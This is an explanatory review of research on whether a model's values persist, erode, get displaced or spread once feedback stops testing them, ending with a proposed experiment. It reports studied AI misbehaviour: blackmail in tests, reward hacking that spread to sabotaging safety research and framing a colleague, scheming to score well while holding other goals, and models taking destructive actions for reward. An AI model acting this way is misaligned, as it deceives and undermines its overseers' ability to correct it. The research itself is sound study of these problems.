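A value here means a disposition that a model shows across situations, including ones that training never covered. An assistant values honesty in this sense if it admits failures on both bookings and refunds, to both polite and angry customers, and when admitting them puts it at a disadvantage. Researchers can measure this by counting how often it admits failures, without settling whether a model has beliefs or feelings. The booking assistant admits one in four failed cancellations, so its rate for that task is 25%.

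Passing a single test is not enough to show that a disposition meets the definition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks, as described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The gains extended beyond the training domains and held up under adversarial pressure, which is closer to what the definition requires.

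Models that show the same approved behavior can also hold different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but adopted different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

There are four main hypotheses about what happens to a value that feedback no longer tests.

| Hypothesis | What happens to the assistant's honesty | Cause |
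|---|---|---|
| Persistence | It stays as it was | The reward gives no reason to change it |
| Erosion | It weakens | Training on other tasks changes shared parameters |
| Substitution | A competing habit displaces it | The competing habit still earns approval |
| Spread | It changes along with other values | The model generalizes from an approved shortcut |

Few experiments on these hypotheses use constant or random feedback. Most use feedback that depends on something else, such as whether an answer is right, and doesn't test the value directly.

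### Persistence

When every response earns the same score, GRPO makes no reward-driven update, so the reward can't change the assistant's honesty. If training also rewards other things, whether the assistant stays honest depends on how far that training moves the model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised training on answers from outside the model. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks had barely changed, while the supervised models' scores had fallen more.

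The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. A simpler method that reinforced right answers without penalizing wrong ones behaved much like GRPO, so the protection against forgetting seems to come from training on the model's own responses.

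Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying conditions, that training on a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the perfect-scoring policy closest to the starting one. If customers approve of everything, every policy scores perfectly and the closest is the starting policy itself, so the theorem predicts that the model's dispositions won't change.

But staying close to the starting policy does not protect a rare disposition. If customers reject only the honest reports of failure, which make up 10% of responses, the closest policy that they always approve is the filtered model from the theory section, which never reports failure honestly. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly tested skills such as programming and general knowledge, and those tests would not reveal such a loss.

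In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested motives more directly. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both versions were then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

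When the two motives later led to different choices of crew, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Raising the price of following the charter had little effect on the first model's choices. Each motive had persisted through thousands of examples that never tested it, though this final stage was supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

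The charter's influence was weaker on rules the examples left out. In another experiment, the examples favored the charter over profit but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version never trained on the charter.

### Erosion

The best-studied example of erosion is the weakening of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics problems, sentiment classification or code. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on as few as 100 harmless examples can sometimes raise the rate of harmful answers to its maximum.

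Random drift would probably not weaken refusals so quickly. If refusals depend on d directions in a model with n parameters, a random step has on average only d/n of its squared length along those directions. With 1,000 such directions and 7 billion parameters, that is about one part in 7 million. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) compares the evidence with a model of random updates and finds that real losses are common and depend on the task. In one study it cites, refusals fell sharply within five training steps. The updates must therefore affect refusals more than random steps would. Updates from coin-flip rewards might do the same, because they also follow the gradients of actual responses.

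*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Refusals may depend mostly on the first few tokens of a response or on a small set of parameters. Another proposal, called elasticity, is that fine-tuning lets a model return toward its pretraining behavior, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals, which would mean the disposition to refuse is recoverable.

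Anthropic's experience suggests that models also fall back on pretraining habits where safety training has gaps. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chats without tools, and the models later misbehaved in tests where they acted through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in training was the main cause. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

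Baines and colleagues found another possible case of erosion when they trained models on an invented programming language. The models trained first on documents describing the language's eight unusual rules, then on example programs that demonstrated four of them. At every model size tested, the models got better at those four rules but worse at the other four. Erosion may be only part of the cause, since examples that never use a rule may also teach a model to avoid it.

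Most of this evidence comes from supervised training on text the model didn't generate. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to an assistant trained only with GRPO on constant approval, but it applies better to one whose developers keep fine-tuning it on new material while its users approve of everything.

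### Substitution

Training can also displace a disposition without penalizing it. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics. Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the reward required one. A model that followed the user's format request would therefore earn the same reward as one that always used a box.

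When the model was instead asked to put its answer after four hash signs, it did so 95% of the time before training. After 100 training steps, the rates in five runs were 60%, 26%, 98%, 60% and 21%. Nearly all the responses that didn't follow the request used a box. In one comparison with a smaller model, the preference for the trained format disappeared when the reward stopped requiring a marker, although that model had seldom followed such requests to begin with.

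Values can be just as easy to displace. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first model's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. Replacing the same number with examples that favored the charter cut the second model's profit choices from 92% to 46%. Both motives weakened even when 10% of the examples favored each side.

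After the 164 examples, the first model still knew the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, but it now followed the charter less often as the price rose. A developer who only asked the assistant about its values would have missed this change. The result is also a reason to be wary of near-constant approval, because a value can weaken even if only 2% of the examples go against it.

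Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, provide a mathematical model of how long a learned rule lasts once training rewards breaking it. Their learner counts past rewards. If people rewarded following the rule h times and later training has rewarded breaking it n times, the learner breaks it with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

| Rewards for following the rule | Contrary rewards before it breaks the rule half the time | Contrary rewards before a first violation is likely |
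|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column gives the point at which at least one violation becomes more likely than not. It grows only with the square root of h, so long training in a rule delays the first violation much less than it delays a complete reversal. If 100 copies of the learner act at once, the 37 falls to 4.

The protection depends on memory of earlier rewards. If a learner instead moves 10% of the way toward the latest reward each time, seven contrary rewards are enough to make it break the rule half the time, however long it trained before. Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks. A network that kept training on its full history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 contrary rewards per situation. Networks that trained only on the latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after an average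 of 3.5 per situation.

The study didn't test language models, but they may be closer to the forgetful networks because they don't normally retrain on their full history. The formula assumes that exactly one of the two actions earns a reward each time, so it doesn't cover customers who approve of both.

### Spread

Rewarding a shortcut can change a model's behavior beyond the task where it learned the shortcut. The best-known example is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. As Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks went on to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research in other settings. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

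Jose and Stastny replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so exploits passed where correct code would fail. After only 24 training steps, the models that learned to exploit the tests also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could frame a colleague. Models whose training prompt permitted the exploits scored about the same as models that never learned them.

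Giving permission through documents did not reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of exploits, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55, compared with 0.25–0.36 for models that had learned the exploits without the documents. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

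The effect of permission in the prompt is not fully settled. Golechha and colleagues, whose work Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that where permission works, it may simply tie the habit to a particular prompt instead of changing what the habit means to the model. Two Qwen models exploited a flaw nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included an instruction encouraging it, and almost never once the instruction was removed.

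The rewards in these experiments were informative because exploits scored higher than honest attempts. If a grader passes everything, exploits have no such advantage. A lenient grader is riskier if it always passes shortcuts but sometimes fails honest work. Customers who thank the assistant for false confirmations but complain about honest reports create a similar incentive, and the resulting dishonesty might spread to other tasks. None of these studies tested whether this happens with real users' approval.

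### Whether approval becomes the goal

All four hypotheses are about how training changes a model. But a model that aims at approval could change its behavior without any training, as soon as it notices that a customer approves of everything.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and those may be directed at something else. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An assistant that is not a reward optimizer could go on admitting failures after approval stops depending on it, because it never admitted them for the sake of approval. A reward optimizer would have no reason to be honest with a customer whose approval is fixed, or even to do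 what the customer asked, such as cancel a booking.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, a family that includes GRPO. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another discussion, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, notes that learning and acting are separate in an agent that stops training before deployment, but not in one that keeps learning. An assistant that trains every night keeps learning, so what it does today affects which goals it has tomorrow.

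Training can produce reward optimizers, at least when researchers intend it to. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which a model took destructive actions to get reward but seemed normal in chat tests. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that scores well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Many different goals would lead to the same scores, so the reward no longer selects among them. Under what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the model's goal then stays fixed. Alternatively, the goal may "float around" under influences such as regularization (training terms that favor simpler or smaller parameters). If the model expected its goal to change a lot, it might lose its reason to score well, though the reason could survive in weaker form if it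 expected only small changes.

Constant approval also stops the reward from selecting among goals, even when the model isn't scheming, because an honest assistant and a dishonest one get the same score. Goals will then change only if something else in training changes them. Neither Turner's argument nor Carlsmith's can settle whether that happens.

### The closest tests with reinforcement learning

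A direct test would give a model a disposition, make the reward independent of it, and measure the disposition as training continues. No published experiment appears to do all three cleanly, but two come close.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini trained on stories about AIs that behave well, another trained on stories about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

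On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the three models still differed in the expected order. On most chat tests, the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories ended up about equally well aligned, and on tests where the models acted as agents, the three showed no consistent difference. OpenAI concludes that the effects of the stories tended to disappear during the later training. But the stories may never have affected behavior in situations so unlike them, in which case the later training had little effect to remove. Most chat scores also rose during reinforcement learning, so rewards that ignored the models' values did not generally make the models less aligned.

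Baines and colleagues ran a version of their dispatcher experiment with GRPO on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After supervised training on the ambiguous assignments, the model trained on the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same kind of assignments, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the charter model's advantage shrank only slightly over 256 steps. In its reasoning, the model often drew on ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

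This result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning preserved more than supervised training. The reward may have depended on the motive in practice, which could explain the difference. Finding the cheapest crew takes one comparison, while following the charter means applying several rules in order. Suppose the model finds the right crew 95% of the time by comparing prices and 70% of the time by applying the charter. Comparing prices then earns more reward on average, even though both methods give the same answer when applied without error. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them, and they ran most conditions only once.

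In other studies, the reward still depends on whether the model acts on the value. Kutasov and colleagues found that values taught through documents persisted through reinforcement learning and that behavior kept improving, but their training rewarded harmless behavior. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment in which a language model first learns a rule from human feedback and then earns rewards only for completing tasks. That reward favors breaking the rule whenever it interferes with a task, so the experiment would test whether a new goal replaces the rule more than whether the rule persists without feedback.

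### A design for a direct test

The booking assistant suggests a cleaner experiment. Researchers would train two versions with equal skill, one that admits 90% of its failures and one that admits 10%. The booking tool would then fail at random in half of the rollouts, so that honesty could not affect success. For each outcome, honest and dishonest reports would have to earn the same average reward:

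average reward (honest report, given the outcome) = average reward (dishonest report, given the outcome)

Copies of both versions would continue training under different rewards.

| Reward | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | How much the measurements vary by themselves |
| Same score for everything | The KL penalty and other terms that don't depend on reward |
| Coin flips | Noise in the updates |
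| Score for successful cancellations only | Learning a task that is unrelated to honesty |
| Score for cancellations and honest reports | Whether continued feedback maintains honesty |

The second row should include an imitation recipe as well as GRPO, because GRPO without other terms would leave the model unchanged. Adding unrelated supervised training to some copies would test erosion. A final group could receive thanks for every confirmation and complaints about every admission. This deliberately unequal feedback would test substitution and spread.

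At regular intervals, the researchers would measure honesty about cancellations and about tasks the training never covered, as well as honesty when admitting failure has a downside. They would also test other values, such as refusing harmful requests, and compare each version's statements about honesty with its behavior. About 200 failures per version would be enough to detect a fall in honesty from 90% to 80% at the usual statistical standards. The number of training runs matters more, because a single run on coin-flip rewards can produce almost any result.

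Starting with two versions helps separate the explanations. If values persist, the gap between the versions stays at 80 points. If honesty erodes toward the original model's habits, both versions move toward that model's rate. If a competing habit takes over, both move toward whichever report is easier to produce or earns more approval. If the effects of the new training spread, refusals or other behavior that it never covered would change too.
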